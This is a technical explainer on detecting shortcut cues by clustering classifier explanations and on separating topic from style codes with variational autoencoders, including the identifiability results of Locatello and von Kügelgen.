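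Clear groups were also the exception. For most of the 20 kinds of object, the eigenvalues suggested one connected cloud.

### A less favourable test

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender give an example in which the groups match the cues exactly. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The explanations for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for zeros the classifier recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

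We hope to see the same for topic and style, but this example is unusually easy. The colour was either present or absent, appeared only on zeros, and appeared on half of them. Few stylistic cues are like this. Formality, for instance, is a matter of degree.

For their main tests, which were harder, Delzer and Bender used five image collections, four of them in two versions, and tried to tell from the explanations alone which pictures contained a confound. They obtained usable groups for five of the nine versions. The results were consistently accurate only for the simplest collection, in which the confound was the brightness of the background behind a small square.

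In portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender, the explanations often grouped by background colour instead. In another collection, smiling faces tended to have a bolder watermark. Of the 30 unsmiling faces the method assigned to the bold-watermark group, only 20% belonged there. This is a poor result for a cue that resembles the source tag, although every picture had the watermark and only its opacity varied.

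Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. Plots made with t-SNE often showed a smooth progression from low to high values of the confound. Plots made with UMAP had sharper groups but tended to split the largest one, so the number of visible groups depended partly on the plotting method. Delzer and Bender also tried many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the confound would have found the same groups.

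The tests were deliberately hard. In most versions, the smallest groups had only ten pictures out of 1,000, so the method might do better when both kinds of decision are common. But an auditor doesn't know in advance how common each kind is.

### Groups of explanations in text

For text, an explanation is usually a set of important words. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for sufficient input subsets, small sets of words that are enough to produce the decision on their own. If *f* is the classifier's score and τ is the threshold for the decision, a subset *S* of the text *x* must satisfy

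f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the text with every word outside *S* replaced by an uninformative average. To find a subset, they remove words one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least. Then they put words back, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. They mask that subset and repeat the search until the remaining words no longer support the decision.

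Carter and colleagues applied this to beer reviews that a neural network had scored as positive about aroma. They measured the difference between two subsets with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct words in the two subsets that appear in both. They grouped the subsets with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

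Three of the groups were general praise ("smell amazing wonderful"), fruit ("grapefruit mango pineapple") and dessert ("creme brulee decadent"). The fruit and dessert words describe what the beer smells like, so those groups are topical rather than stylistic. Praise is sentiment, which is neither topic nor style by the definitions used so far.

The groups were still useful for comparing classifiers. When Carter and colleagues pooled the subsets from two networks that performed about equally well, the groups "delicious" and "very nice" came entirely from one network, while 70% of a group about complex aromas came from the other. The first network seems to have relied more on praise that could apply to any aspect of the beer.

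In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) used a different kind of explanation. They calculated each word's salience from how sensitive the classifier's output is to that word, and kept only the five most salient words in each text. They then clustered these explanations with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average.

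To check the method, they added pairs of artificial marker words to film reviews and trained BERT to follow the markers regardless of the review's opinion. One of the three resulting groups contained all 227 reviews with a pair of markers and nothing else. They then turned to ordinary film reviews from the website IMDB and clustered 2,500 that a classifier had judged negative, this time into five groups:

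| Share of reviews | Words with the highest average salience |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |

The group of numbers is clearly different from the rest. In this group, 98% of the reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which gives away the answer, although the group includes only half of the 245 reviews with such a rating. When Ebert and colleagues clustered BERT's internal representations of the reviews instead, only 12% of the reviews in the best group had a rating, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Clustering explanations can therefore reveal a cue that clustering representations misses.

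The other four groups look more like pieces of one large group. Two of them share four of their five words, and "terrible", "horrible", "worst" and "bad" each appear in three. Ebert and colleagues report similar results with other numbers of groups, but this doesn't show that five, or any other number, is right.

The closest thing to a stylistic group came from the analysis of comments on Wikipedia edits, which a classifier had to label as toxic or non-toxic. In one dense cluster of non-toxic comments, every comment began with "redirect talk:". This prefix is formatting, which counts as style in the broad sense, but it is a fixed label and not a habit of writing. The method can therefore detect a stylistic cue that always appears in the same words.

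### Mixtures instead of groups

A decision may also depend on several cues at once, in which case assigning it to one group is misleading. *ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) instead represents each decision as a mixture of "topics". The method explains classifiers of tabular data, such as loan applications, and a topic here is a pattern of values that tend to occur together with a label, not the subject of a text.

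The method turns each row of a table into an artificial document. Each value becomes a "word", and so does the label that the classifier gave the row. The method repeats a value more often if it is typical of that label. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical model for finding themes in documents, then extracts a set number of topics and estimates how much of each topic a document contains. A rejected loan application might be 70% "low income and high debt" and 30% "unstable employment".

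Georgara and colleagues tested this on data about loans, lung cancer, wine and air quality, and on artificial data in which they had planted known patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the extracted topics and the planted patterns ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. With ten features and two labels, the average was 0.82 with four planted patterns and 0.62 with twenty.

A mixture seems a better description than separate groups for a classifier that combines topic and style. However, like a probe, this method can pick up features the classifier doesn't use. Every feature contributes words to the document, so one that is merely correlated with the label can appear in a topic. We also have to choose the number of topics in advance, so we can't use the method to find how many types of decision there are.

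### Types or a continuum?

K-means always returns the number of groups it was asked for, even if the data form a continuum. These groups can match topic-driven and style-driven decisions closely, as the linear rule 2*t* + *s* from earlier shows. Define the topic share of a decision as

|2*t*| / (|2*t*| + |*s*|),

the fraction of the total contribution, ignoring signs, that comes from topic. A decision is topic-driven when this share is above 50%. If *t* and *s* are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, about 10% of decisions have a share between 45% and 55%. This is as many as if the shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so no gap separates the two types.

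If we use k-means to split these shares into two groups anyway, the boundary falls at about 55%. The groups have average topic shares of 35% and 76%, and they match the true types for about 94% of decisions. An auditor could easily conclude that the classifier decides in two distinct ways, even though it applies the same rule to every text.

Sufficient input subsets can create an even stronger illusion of distinct types. Carter and colleagues point out that under a linear rule, any feature whose contribution reaches the threshold by itself forms its own subset. For 2*t* + *s*, a subset can therefore only be topic alone, style alone, or both together. These three possibilities are distinct because of the form of the explanation, which lists the features that were enough but not how strong they were, rather than because of the classifier.

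Explanations based on single words also favour topic. Suppose three topical words together raise a score by 1, and a stylistic habit also raises it by 1 through 100 function words. Each topical word contributes about 0.33 and each function word only 0.01. If we keep the five most important words, we keep all three topical words but only two of the 100 function words. The decision will look topic-driven although topic and style contributed equally.

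Syntax and rhythm are even harder to detect because they depend on word order, which both Carter and colleagues' distance and Ebert and colleagues' vectors ignore. Ebert and colleagues also removed punctuation from their published word lists, although a slash remained. The lack of stylistic groups in these studies is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers ignored style.

### Checking the groups

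An auditor can check whether groups are stable by clustering many random samples of the decisions and counting how often each pair of decisions lands in the same group. If the pairings change a lot between samples, the groups are probably accidental. But stability doesn't prove that the groups are separate. In the linear example, a large enough sample would put the boundary near 55% every time.

A better test of separation compares the data with a one-group model. The auditor fits a single smooth distribution to the explanations, draws perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets from it, and clusters each in the same way as the real data. If the real eigengap is larger than nearly all the artificial ones, that distribution describes the explanations poorly. The real explanations might still form a single cloud of a different shape, so several distributions are worth trying.

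It also helps to cluster the inputs themselves and compare those clusters with the clusters of explanations. Reviews of fruity beers may form a group because they resemble each other, even if the classifier handles every review in the same way. When Lapuschkin and colleagues made this comparison for the horse pictures, the pictures clustered by scene and colour, and the groups based on the source tag appeared only in the explanations.

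These checks don't show what a group means. To find that out, the auditor has to change the inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Changing the topic should flip nearly all the labels in a topic-driven group and almost none in a style-driven group, and changing the style should do the opposite. The auditor still needs the test for separation, because under the linear rule, reversing *t* or *s* would correctly classify every decision as topic-driven or style-driven even though the decisions form a continuum.

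None of the studies discussed here tests whether a text classifier's decisions form separate topic-driven and style-driven groups. The best evidence for distinct groups comes from images, and the groups found in text mostly reflect subject matter, sentiment or fixed phrases. A direct test would need texts in which topic and style vary independently, and explanations that can represent a stylistic habit as one cue instead of spreading it over many words.

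## How does a variational autoencoder split a text into two codes?

A style code is meant to hold a whole stylistic habit in one vector, alongside a topic code for the subject. Researchers usually compute these codes with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Separating topic from style requires adding losses to the VAE's standard training objective and using training texts in which the two vary at least partly independently.

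### Encoding and decoding a text

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns a text *x* into a code *z* (a fairly short list of numbers), and a decoder network, which rebuilds the text from the code. A text decoder usually works word by word, estimating the probability of each word from the code and the words before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x|z), the probability of the whole text given the code. If a decoder gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, then p(x|z) = 0.02 and log p(x|z) = −3.9. (Logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Training adjusts both networks to bring log p(x|z) closer to zero.

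A plain autoencoder maps each text to a single point, and the decoder may produce nonsense from the points between texts. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder maps each text to a probability distribution over codes. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model draws the number from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution they define. The decoder has to rebuild the text from any code this draw is likely to produce, so neighbouring codes come to represent similar texts. This helps an auditor who wants to change a code slightly and read the resulting text.

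### The evidence lower bound

Kingma and Welling assume that each text arises in two steps. Chance picks a code from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and the decoder then produces a text from that code. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number. The probability of a text is its average probability over all possible codes,

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz.

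We would like to train the model to make this as high as possible for real texts, but nobody can compute the integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network. The VAE gets around this with the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)].

Here E_q is the average over codes drawn from q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

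By the rules of probability, log p(x) = log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log p(z|x) for every code. Averaging both sides over q(z|x), then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)).

The last term compares the encoder's distribution with p(z|x), the true distribution of codes that could have produced the text. We can't compute this term, but it is never negative, so the other two terms together are at most log p(x). Together they form the evidence lower bound, which training maximises. The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the text well, and the second penalises moving the text's codes away from the prior.

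Suppose there are only two possible codes, A and B, equally likely under the prior. The decoder gives a certain text a probability of 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B, so p(x) = 0.2 and log p(x) = −1.61. If the encoder assigns the text to each code with 50% probability, the bound is −1.75. If it assigns 25% to A and 75% to B, which are the true probabilities given the text, the bound equals log p(x). Improving the encoder closes the gap between the bound and log p(x), while improving the decoder raises log p(x) itself.

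### What it costs to store something in the code

For a code of one number with a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term has a simple formula:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. Some other values show what the penalty depends on:

| μ | σ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
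| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 |

If the encoder gives a text μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the text's code is then a random draw from the prior and contains no information about the text. Moving the mean away from 0 or narrowing the distribution makes the code more informative and increases the penalty. When the code has many numbers, the total penalty is the sum of their individual penalties.

The random draw creates a problem for training, which needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. Kingma and Welling solve it by drawing a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian and computing

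z = μ + σε.

The reparameterisation trick computes the code as μ + σε, where ε is random noise. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the code is 0.8. Raising μ by 0.01 would raise the code by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 would lower it by 0.004. The randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the encoder, so ordinary training methods work. In Kingma and Welling's experiments, one draw of ε per example was enough if each training step used about 100 examples.

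### Two codes with one decoder

To store topic and style separately, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in a topic code z_t and a style code z_s. The decoder receives both. The loss is

−E_q[log p(x|z_t, z_s)] + β_t KL(q(z_t|x)‖p(z_t)) + β_s KL(q(z_s|x)‖p(z_s)),

where the weights β_t and β_s are both 1 in the standard VAE.

Nothing in this loss refers to topic or style. If the codes are the same size and have the same weight, swapping their contents or mixing topic and style in both leaves the loss unchanged. Making the style code much smaller doesn't solve this, because a few numbers can still hold some information about the topic.

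John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, added four losses to determine which information goes into each code. They worked with short sentences from reviews and treated sentiment as the style. Their topic code, which they call the content space, has 128 numbers, and their style code has 8.

A simple classifier on the style code was trained together with the encoder to predict whether the sentence is positive or negative. This training puts sentiment into the style code but doesn't stop the encoder from also storing it in the topic code.

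To keep sentiment out of the topic code, training uses an adversary, another classifier that learns to predict sentiment from that code while the encoder stays fixed. The encoder is then updated to maximize the entropy of the adversary's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. A prediction of 90% positive and 10% negative has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and an even split has the maximum, 0.69. The two updates alternate throughout training, so the adversary keeps adapting as the codes change. Maximizing the adversary's uncertainty is safer than maximizing its errors, because if it were always wrong about a two-way label, reversing its predictions would recover the label.

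To keep the subject in the topic code, John and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the sentence's bag of words from that code. A bag of words lists which words occur and how often, ignoring order. They left out grammatical words and the sentiment words on a published list. For "the soup was bland and the waiter was rude", this leaves "soup" and "waiter", each with roughly half the weight in the target. Another adversary tries to predict the same bag of words from the style code, and the encoder again learns to make the adversary's predictions uncertain.

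The codes were tested by replacing a sentence's style code with the average style code of the opposite sentiment and decoding the result. A separate classifier then checked whether the sentiment had changed. It was 97% accurate on ordinary Yelp reviews. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that the original and new sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them.

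| Losses | Sentiment changed | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder loss only | 10.6% | 0.47 |
| With sentiment classifier | 76.7% | 0.33 |
| With sentiment adversary | 78.2% | 0.23 |
| With both | 91.2% | 0.17 |
| With both, plus the bag-of-words losses | 93.4% | 0.47 |

With the standard loss alone, replacing the style code rarely changed the sentiment, so the decoder must have been getting the sentiment from the other code. Adding the two sentiment losses fixed this, but much of the subject disappeared from the output until the bag-of-words losses were added. A model that leaves a sentence largely unchanged will share many words with it, so the high overlap in the top row isn't evidence of success.

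The variational part of the model contributed little to the separation. With the same four losses, a deterministic autoencoder stored sentiment in its style code just as reliably, and its topic code contained slightly less of it. A classifier could predict sentiment from that topic code with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the VAE and 60.2% for always guessing the more common label. However, 93.4% of the VAE's rewritten sentences had the intended sentiment, compared with 88.3% of the deterministic autoencoder's.

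The bag-of-words target also depends on which words the researchers chose by hand to leave out. When John and colleagues used the full vocabulary, the share of sentences whose sentiment changed fell to 82.2%. Removing sentiment words makes sense when sentiment is the style, but there is no comparable list for an author's style. Leaving out grammatical words is a reasonable start. The topic code then no longer has to store them, but the style code may not store them either.

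### Measuring the dependence between the codes

An adversary looks for a particular label in a code. A more general approach is to reduce the mutual information between the two codes, the measure used earlier for how much a Bible passage reveals about its translation. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train their encoder to minimise

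I(z_t;z_s) − I(z_t;x) − I(z_s;y),

where *y* is the style label. The topic code should tell us a lot about the text and the style code a lot about the label, while neither should tell us much about the other.

Exact mutual information is hard to compute for long codes, so Cheng and colleagues use bounds. To increase a quantity, it is enough to raise a lower bound on it. For the style code, that bound is

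I(z_s;y) ≥ H(y) + E[log q(y|z_s)],

where q(y|z_s) is a classifier's estimate of the label. Since H(y) is fixed by the data, raising the bound simply means training the classifier, just as John and colleagues did. For the topic code, a second decoder has to rebuild the sentence from that code alone. This replaces the bag of words and needs no word list. It also works partly against the goal, because rebuilding the whole sentence is easier if the topic code contains style too.

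Reducing the dependence between the codes requires an upper bound on it, since lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the dependence falls. Cheng and colleagues train a network to estimate p(z_s|z_t), the probability of a style code given a topic code. They compare how well the network predicts each text's style code from that text's own topic code and from the topic codes of other texts. The difference is their estimate of the dependence. It is zero if the codes are independent, because other texts' topic codes then predict the style code equally well.

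For example, suppose each code has two equally common values, and the two codes match in 90% of texts. The average log probability of the style code is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.33 given the topic code of the same text, and 0.5 log 0.9 + 0.5 log 0.1 = −1.20 given the topic code of a random text. The upper bound is the difference, 0.88 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.37. But if the network had not learned the match and always predicted 50%, the estimate would have been zero. So in practice, the bound is reliable only if the network predicts well, and an adversary has the same weakness.

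On Yelp reviews, adding this bound raised the share of rewritten sentences with the intended sentiment from 79.1% to 85.7%. It also raised their similarity to the original, measured by shared words and phrases, from 27.5 to 35.2 on a scale of 100. A VAE without any of the extra terms reached 52.1% on sentiment, which is probably not much better than John and colleagues' 10.6%. Cheng and colleagues took the new style code from another sentence, which may well have had the same sentiment as the original, so even copying the original could give the intended sentiment about half the time.

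Their version of John and colleagues' model scored 85.0% and 34.9, almost the same as their own model's scores. On this task, the new method's main advantage was that it needed no hand-made word lists.

### Heavier penalties

Another way to encourage separation is to increase the weight β on the KL term. In the β-VAE, which researchers developed for images, β is greater than 1. To explain why this might work, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL term over all training examples into three parts:

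average KL = I(z;n) + KL(q(z)‖Π_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j)‖p(z_j)).

Here *n* identifies the example, z_j is one number in the code, and q(z) is the overall distribution of codes, the average of the encoder's distributions over all examples. The term I(z;n) measures how much information the code contains about which example it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero only if the numbers in the code are mutually independent across the examples. The remaining term measures how far each number's overall distribution is from its prior.

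A larger β penalises all three, so it makes the numbers more independent but also removes information about the input. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between separation and reconstruction. Chen and colleagues instead put the extra weight only on the total correlation. In their tests on simple shapes and computer-generated faces, this gave a better balance, although some training runs still separated the factors poorly.

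For a model with two codes, the total correlation equals I(z_t;z_s), the quantity that Cheng and colleagues reduce, plus the total correlation within the topic code and within the style code. An auditor doesn't need to reduce the whole sum, because only the two codes have to be independent of each other. Two numbers within the topic code can be related, as "contains a corpse" and "contains a detective" would be.

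### Why separate encoders are not enough

It may seem safer to give each code its own encoder. Man and colleagues do this in EAVAE, their authorship model, and assume that

q(z_s, z_c|d) = q(z_s|d) q(z_c|d),

where *d* is a document, z_s its style code and z_c its content code, called the topic code here. They present this factorisation as a way of disentangling style from content. However, it only says that the codes are independent given one document. Once we know the document, the random noise in one code tells us nothing about the noise in the other. The codes can still be strongly related across documents.

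Suppose half the stories in a corpus are terse crime stories and half are florid romances. The topic encoder outputs a mean of 1 for crime and −1 for romance, and the style encoder outputs a mean of 1 for terse prose and −1 for florid prose. Both encoders use a standard deviation of 0.5 and separate noise, so the factorisation holds exactly for every story.

A formula that Wang and colleagues give in their survey shows what happens across the corpus. The covariance of the codes, which measures how much they vary together, is the average covariance within documents plus the covariance of the documents' means:

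| | Variance of each code | Covariance of the two codes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a document | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between document means | 1 | 1 |
| Whole corpus | 1.25 | 1 |

The correlation across the corpus is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8. The style code has the same sign as the topic code in about 96% of stories.

In this example, each encoder responds to the right property. But the style encoder receives the whole story, so it could produce the same means based on the presence of detectives, regardless of the prose. The factorisation would still hold, and the decoder would rebuild the stories just as well. If a classifier's decision then depended on the style code, an auditor couldn't tell whether it depended on terse prose or on crime.

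The extra losses don't solve this either. A bag-of-words target trains the topic code to distinguish crime from romance, while an adversarial loss penalises it for encoding whether the prose is terse or florid. In this corpus genre and style coincide, so the result depends on how the two losses are weighted. If the adversarial loss dominates, the topic code can still distinguish a murder from a burglary but not a crime story from a romance.

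A different corpus would help. If 10% of the stories in each genre had the other genre's style, we could give those stories nine times the weight in training, making topic and style independent. Weighting can't do this if there are no such stories. Chen and colleagues tested a milder imbalance in images of faces, where the most common combination of two pose angles was four times as likely as the rarest. Their method could still separate the angles, but it was less likely to do so than with balanced data.

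*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) makes the same requirement explicit in a theorem, under which content and style separate if three losses all reach zero. The first measures reconstruction error, the second how much the style code changes when only the content changes, and the third how much the content code changes when only the style changes. The theorem assumes that content and style are independent across texts, which is false for the crime and romance corpus. Man and colleagues don't rely on the factorisation alone either. They also train on pairs of documents by one author about different topics and pairs by different authors about similar topics.

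### When the decoder ignores the code

A VAE for text can also fail by storing nothing about the text in its code, which is called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text, so the KL term is zero and the code is noise. The decoder then works as an ordinary language model and predicts each word only from the words before it.

Maximizing the evidence lower bound doesn't always prevent the decoder from ignoring the code. Suppose a decoder without any code already predicts the texts as well as possible, with an average loss of 60 nats per text. A code that carries 4 nats of information about the text can lower this loss to 56 at best. But the KL term is then at least 4, because I(z;n) is one of its three parts and the others can't be negative. The total is still at least 60, so using the code doesn't improve the objective. Real decoders are less than perfect and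 can benefit from a code, but the benefit shrinks as they get better at predicting text from the preceding words.

The style code may be particularly vulnerable to collapse, because a good decoder that has seen ten florid words will predict a florid eleventh even without a style code. A collapsed style code is also easy to mistake for a well-separated one, since it is independent of the topic code, no adversary can predict the topic from it, and its total correlation is zero. Researchers should therefore check the average KL of each code before testing separation. If it is close to zero, the code carries almost no information about the text.

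A common remedy is KL annealing, which starts training with a KL weight near zero and raises it gradually, so that the decoder learns to use the code before the penalty takes effect. John and colleagues raise the weight only to 0.03, far below the standard value of 1. A number in the code with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 then adds about 0.025 nats to the loss instead of 0.82. But the codes of real texts can drift far from the prior under such a small penalty, so codes drawn from the prior may decode badly. This matters less to an auditor who only swaps the codes of real texts.

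Another remedy sets a target *C* for the amount of information and replaces the KL penalty with γ|KL − C|, where γ is a large weight. This penalizes storing too little information as well as too much. Wang and colleagues describe a version that raises *C* gradually from zero. Developers can also weaken the decoder, for instance by hiding some of the preceding words during training, but this makes the output somewhat less fluent. The sentiment-classification and bag-of-words losses help too, because they train the encoder to keep information in the codes even if the decoder doesn't use it.

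The KL term can also be dropped altogether. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, removed it from VAEs that learn to classify texts from both labelled and unlabelled examples, and found that the term was of no use for this purpose and that training was faster without it.

### VAEs built on large language models

John et al. and Cheng et al. used small recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time, and designed their models for style transfer. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that recent systems can change a text's style without separating it from the content. Those systems are of little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a decision depends on style or content.

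Newer text VAEs use pretrained language models as encoder and decoder. In *LaDiR* (2025), the encoder is a fine-tuned language model that reads written reasoning together with extra trainable vectors. Two linear layers turn its output into means and variances, from which the model samples a short series of codes. A second language model, with fixed parameters, rebuilds the reasoning from these codes. The mathematics has changed little since 2013. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), most language VAEs based on the transformer, the standard design of current language models, still use a Gaussian prior because it is easy to compute with and sample from.

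EAVAE, by Man and colleagues, has components similar to LaDiR's, but unlike LaDiR it separates topic from style. It inserts a style code and a content code into a prompt in place of two word embeddings, and a language model generates the document from that prompt. The same model also has to judge from two style codes whether their documents have the same author, and from two content codes whether their documents have similar topics. This gives both codes a use besides reconstruction, which matters more when the decoder is a large language model, because it can predict most of a document from the preceding words alone.

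## Can topic and style be separated without labels?

A model can't reliably separate topic from style by learning from texts alone, because many different pairs of topic and style codes explain the same texts equally well. Under certain assumptions, pairs of texts that share a topic, or several collections that differ in style, can be enough to separate the two without a label for every text.

Separating topic from style without labels requires both factors to be identifiable. A factor is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reversing its sign.

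### Rotating the codes

Suppose each text in a corpus comes from a topic number *t* and a style number *s*, which are independent and have standard Gaussian distributions. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

u = (t + s)/√2,

v = (s − t)/√2.

The new numbers *u* and *v* each mix topic and style equally. But they also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they too are independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives *u* and *v* can compute t = (u − v)/√2 and s = (u + v)/√2, then continue like the original decoder. It gives each text the same probability as the original decoder does, so no number of texts can show which pair of codes is right.

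| Story | *t* | *s* | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse crime story | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Florid crime story | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Terse romance | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Florid romance | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

An auditor who changed *u* from 1.41 to −1.41 and left *v* alone would turn a terse crime story into a florid romance.

The rotation can also change whether a decision appears topic-driven or style-driven. The classifier 2*t* + *s* from earlier becomes (3*u* − *v*)/√2. The text with *t* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, whose decision is style-driven, has *u* = 0.78 and *v* = 0.49. Flipping the sign of *u* changes the logit from 1.3 to −2.0, while flipping the sign of *v* changes it to 2.0. If the auditor has mistaken *u* for topic and *v* for style, the decision will look topic-driven.

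The VAE's training objective can sometimes distinguish the two pairs, because a standard encoder adds independent noise to each number. Suppose a text determines *t* with a standard deviation of 0.1 and *s* with one of 0.5. The uncertainty about *u* and *v* is then correlated, which the encoder can't represent, and the evidence lower bound is about 0.96 nats lower for the rotated codes. If the standard deviations are equal, the bound is the same for both pairs. Any difference therefore depends only on how precisely the text determines each number, not on whether the numbers represent topic and style.

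Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any prior with two or more independent factors, Gaussian or not, there are infinitely many ways to transform the code so that every new number depends on every old one but the distribution stays the same. With a uniform prior, for example, one can convert each number to a Gaussian variable, rotate the code, and reverse the conversion.

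The theorem allows topic and style to be separated without labels on real data, but only if the model has an inductive bias that matches how the data arose. An inductive bias is an assumption built into the model that favours some solutions over others.

### Twelve thousand models

To see whether existing methods have a suitable bias, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images, such as shapes, cars and toys. They compared six VAE methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths, and trained each combination 50 times with different random seeds. They knew the true factors behind each image, such as shape and position, so they could score how well each model separated them.

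On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the evidence lower bound, which can both be computed without labels, reliably predicted which runs had separated the factors. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the best method and penalty strength on labelled images, then applying them to new runs. On the same collection, with the same measure of separation but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different collection, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the measure also changed.

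The penalties made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But for most methods, stronger penalties made the encoder's means more correlated, and researchers usually use the means as the representation. An auditor using the means therefore can't infer from a low training loss that they are independent.

All this evidence comes from unsupervised methods applied to images, so it is indirect evidence about text. There is little reason to be more optimistic about text, though, because its true factors are harder to list and score.

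### Pairs that share a topic

Pairs of inputs can rule out the rotated codes. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs made by altering an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. They define content as whatever always stays the same within a pair and style as whatever may change. The encoder *g* learns a content code by minimising

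E[‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²] − H(g(x)),

where *x* and *x′* are the two members of a pair and H is the entropy of the codes. The first term is small only if both members get similar codes. The entropy term keeps the encoder from giving every input the same code, and rewards it for keeping everything that the pair shares.

For text, the natural equivalent is a pair of paraphrases with the same topic and different styles. For example, a terse and a florid version of one crime story both have *t* = 1, so the squared distance between them is 0 in a code that holds *t*. A code that holds *u* has values of 1.41 and 0, so the squared distance is 2. We can therefore use the pairs to distinguish *t* from *u*, which we couldn't do with the texts alone.

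The theorem guarantees block-identifiability. If *c* is the true content and ĉ the learned code, then

ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function *h*. The code contains all the information about content and nothing else, but the individual factors may be mixed within it. A topic code might combine "contains a corpse" and "contains a detective" in both of its numbers, for example. This is enough for an auditor who only wants to change the whole topic or the whole style.

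Unlike Locatello and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't assume that the factors are independent. It does assume that:

- a smooth, reversible process turns continuous factors into the observed data
- every combination of content and style has some probability
- every style factor sometimes changes within a pair
- the researcher knows how many numbers the content needs.

Text meets these assumptions only roughly. Words are discrete, so a text can't change smoothly, and two slightly different styles may produce the same sentence. The right code size is also unknown. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a code that was too small lost some of the content, while one that was too large also encoded style in the extra space, because this raised the entropy.

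Paraphrases are most likely to violate the assumption that every style factor changes. If a paraphrasing program never changes the length of a sentence, length counts as content. This happened easily in the image experiments when only the colours changed within pairs. A simple classifier scored only 0.42 out of 1 at identifying the object from the content code, although both pictures always showed the same object. The encoder had apparently encoded easier features that the pictures shared. When the pairs differed in both colour and cropping, the score was at least 0.97.

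The simulations also show what a good content code looks like when content and style are related. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true factors that a flexible model could predict from the content code. Each style factor changed in 75% of pairs.

| Relations in the simulated data | Content, R² | Style, R² |
|---|---|---|
| All factors independent | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Factors related within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
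| Style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 could occur even if the separation worked. If romances are usually florid, even a perfect topic code will predict florid prose. The 0.37 is harder to explain this way, because content and style were independent in that simulation. It suggests that some style remained in the code.

### Pairs that share a style

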